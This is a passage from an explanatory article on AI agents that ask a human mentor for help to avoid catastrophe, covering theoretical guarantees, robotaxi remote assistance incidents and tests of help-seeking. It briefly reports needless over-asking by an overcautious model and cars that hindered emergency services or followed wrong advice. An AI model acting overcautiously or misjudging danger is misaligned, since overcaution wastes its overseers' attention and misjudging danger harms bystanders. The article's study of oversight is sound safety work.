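where $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true environment $\mu$, and $c_E$ is its initial belief in the twin divided by $w(\mu)$. Say the agent gives the true environment a probability of 1%, and the twin a thousandth of that. For a 99% guarantee, $\beta$ must be 0.9999999. At $\beta=0.99$ the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. A long period in which the mentor takes every action can help, because it strengthens the agent's belief in the true environment. If that belief rises to 50%, $\beta=0.999995$ is enough.

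The protection applies to unprecedented events whether they are good or bad, so the mentor may have to make the first delivery to the balcony. And if the mentor once runs over the cat's tail, the theorem no longer prevents the robot from doing the same. But the agent can learn to do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

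The theorem holds only if the true environment is among the models the agent considers. This is a mild assumption for an idealized agent that considers every environment a program could compute, but no computer could run such an agent. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is tractable only with a very simple set of models. An ensemble of five neural networks contains neither the real living room nor a twin in which touching something soft ends all reward. All five networks may also be wrong about the cat in the same way. A real robot built on this idea would therefore be more cautious than one without it, but the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

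### Asking when the nearest known state is too far away

Plaut and colleagues avoid the enormous set of world models by measuring how far the present state is from states the agent already knows. They use the term *local generalization* for the assumption that what the mentor would do in one state is almost as safe in a similar state. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action there. For any other state $s'$, the assumption is

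$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

The left side is the difference in safety between the mentor's action for this state and the action the mentor chose in $s'$. $L$ is the most that this difference can grow per unit of distance.

Suppose the risk can change by at most 0.02 per meter, and the nearest known state is 0.5 m away. Reusing the mentor's action from there adds a risk of up to $0.02\times0.5=0.01$. A robot that tolerates an added risk of at most 0.005 must ask the mentor for help. It could act alone only if the nearest known state were within 0.25 m.

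In the algorithm, an ordinary learner first proposes an action. The agent then looks for the nearest state where it asked for help and the mentor chose *that same action*. For example, if the learner proposes that a robot drive on, a state 10 cm away where the mentor stopped does not count. If the nearest matching state is too far away, the agent asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action. Otherwise it does what the learner proposed. It also asks at random on a small share of steps, so that the learner keeps improving even in familiar states.

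#### From correct predictions to high reward

The proof by Plaut and colleagues moves from an easy problem to a hard one in three steps, which they call reductions. It begins with a learner that predicts the mentor's action and receives the right answer every time. This learner makes few mistakes, say five in total, if the mentor's policy belongs to a known and sufficiently simple class.

If the robot hears the answer on only a random 10% of steps, the limit on mistakes grows by at most a factor of ten, to 50. Adding the distance check limits the harm each mistake can do. With the numbers above, a mistake in a familiar state adds at most 0.005 to the risk, and 50 mistakes add at most 0.25. That is still far too much, so the allowed distance has to shrink as the robot's working life gets longer.

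The last reduction turns a safety guarantee into a reward guarantee. An agent can earn less than its mentor because it chooses worse actions in the same states, or because it drifts into worse states. Plaut and colleagues treat that drift as the catastrophe. An algorithm that avoids every such catastrophe almost as well as the mentor must also visit similar states and collect similar reward. Over $T$ steps, the reward it loses is at most $T+1$ times its extra risk of catastrophe.

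The result is that both the regret and the number of requests grow more slowly than time, roughly as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The average loss per step and the share of steps with a request both go to zero. This guarantee is stronger than Mentee's in one important respect, because regret here compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place and followed their own path. A robot that wrecks itself on the first day loses all the reward the mentor would have earned afterward. It also gets around the "Heaven or Hell" problem, since the mentor can show which action leads to Heaven. But the agent is only as safe as the mentor it learns from.

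#### The price of dimension

If neighboring known states must be within 0.25 m of each other, covering a 5-meter line takes 20 of them, a 5-meter square takes 400, and a ten-dimensional cube with 5-meter sides takes about ten trillion. The table shows how the exponent affects regret and the number of requests for help, ignoring constants.

| Dimensions $n$ | Exponent | Over a million steps | Steps until the rate falls to 1% |
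|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | $10^{12}$ |
| 3 | 7/8 | 180,000 | $10^{16}$ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 | $10^{44}$ |

At ten steps a second, $10^8$ steps take about four months and $10^{12}$ take more than 3,000 years. The cup robot needs several numbers to describe its own position, heading and speed, and more to describe the cat's. If it needs ten in all, the formula allows it to ask for help on more than half of its first million steps.

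These are worst-case figures. A robot that mostly drives between a counter and a table visits a tiny part of the possible states. The theorem also assumes that the robot starts with no knowledge, and Plaut and colleagues expect recordings made beforehand to reduce the number of requests for help considerably. They write that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs perfect measurements of distance.

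### When everybody asks at once

In all three designs, the mentor acts within the same time step. If a robot makes ten decisions a second, the mentor has to answer within a tenth of a second. Robotaxis that ask remote staff for advice show what happens when people need longer.

A robot that asks a remote person for help has to wait for the signal to travel and for the person to understand the scene. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report on seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, lists average one-way signal delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo gave 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff overseas. If the person takes five seconds to understand the scene, a robot moving at 1 meter per second travels more than five meters before the answer arrives. The robot therefore has to reach a safe waiting position before it asks, so asking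 can't replace a fallback policy.

There may also be too few people to answer requests for help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 people can give 140 answers a minute. If every car asks once an hour, 50 requests arrive per minute and the staff can keep up. If something makes every car ask once every ten minutes, 300 requests arrive per minute and the queue grows by 160 a minute.

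On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a spike in these requests that day. The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion, although the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections. According to San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

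Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they would cross intersections more decisively. That is reasonable for dark traffic lights, which the cars could already handle, but not for a situation that is new to them. Whoever releases a thousand cup robots should work out how many might ask for help at once, for example after a faulty update, and have enough people to help them or enough safe places for them to wait.

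### A wrong answer about a school bus

On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, reports no crash and notes that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

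The car had behaved correctly until a remote assistant gave it dangerous advice. All seven companies later told Markey's office that their cars would ignore such advice, but this car followed it. Investigators haven't yet determined why the assistant was wrong. Half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas and need only a local driver's license, but that can't explain this mistake because the assistant was in Michigan.

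A robot shouldn't treat a mentor's answer as certain. Suppose the cup robot is 95% sure that the lump under a blanket is the cat, and its owner, who is wrong 1% of the time, says that it isn't. The chance that it is the cat falls only to about 16%. If a second person independently gives the same answer, the chance drops to about 0.2%, but answers from two people who look at the same dark camera image aren't independent. The developers should let a single answer make the robot more cautious, but require better evidence, such as a lifted blanket, before an answer makes it less cautious.

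Asking the mentor to act, as all three theoretical agents do, may be safer than asking for a yes or no. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognize a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never carry out themselves. An owner might approve a route on a screen without noticing the cat, but would probably see it while steering the robot there.

The owner's inattention may get worse as the robot improves. Requests should become rare in the long run, according to the theorems. If they fall from ten a day to one a month, the owner will get out of practice and may start to tap "yes" without looking. The developers can check whether the owner is paying attention by occasionally sending a staged request with a known answer. They should also log how often each robot asks for help, because a rate that never falls means that the robot isn't learning from its mentor. None of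 the seven companies would tell Markey's office how often their cars ask for help.

### Danger that looks familiar

No rule for when to ask for help works if the robot mistakes a new situation for a familiar one. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a 3.1 mm spot isn't similar to a 3 mm one, and a good measure of distance would place them far apart. A cat that ignores the robot at 22 cm but leaps up at 19 cm poses the same problem.

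A learned distance measure can fail more completely. If the robot's internal state represents a cat under a blanket as a cushion, the distance to the nearest known cushion may be almost zero, and the robot won't ask for help. Mentee wouldn't ask either, because it would expect to learn nothing from one more cushion. Nor would the pessimistic agent, because none of its models would predict harm. The three agents use different rules to decide when to ask, but all would fail here because they represent the cat as a cushion.

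Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes may be a real case of cars not asking for help because they didn't recognize the problem. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that California's regulator faulted the cars for "improperly recognizing" the closures. That finding doesn't prove that none of the cars asked for help.

### Experiments with help

Help from a person can improve an agent's performance far more than extra practice. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older language model, on difficult simulated office tasks. Hints from the researchers raised its average score from 0.24 to 0.83, while repeated attempts to learn from its own experience added only 0.04. But the researchers supplied the hints themselves, so the model never had to notice that it needed them.

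*YRC-Bench* (2025) tests how well an agent in a grid world, a video game or a simulated robot task decides when to hand control to an expert. Some of the standard rules use the agent's confidence, for instance the gap between the probabilities of its two most probable actions. Under such a rule, a robot would ask for help if it gave "left" 48% and "right" 45%, but not if it mistook a cat for a cushion and gave "push the cushion" 97%. The experts are programs, so the tests don't include people who are late, tired or distracted.

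The cup robot's developers can test its requests for help in the same room where they test its driving. They should mix ordinary scenes with ones they know are new to it, such as a dummy cat under a blanket, and count how often it fails to ask when it should and how often it asks needlessly. If the robot asks for help in 95% of new situations and meets two a week, it will go ahead without help about five times a year. Needless questions use up the mentor's attention, and if the robot is as overcautious as the best model in the EmbodiSafety tests, its owner will probably stop reading them. The developers should also stage a mentor who doesn't answer, and check that the robot keeps waiting somewhere safe instead of treating silence as permission.
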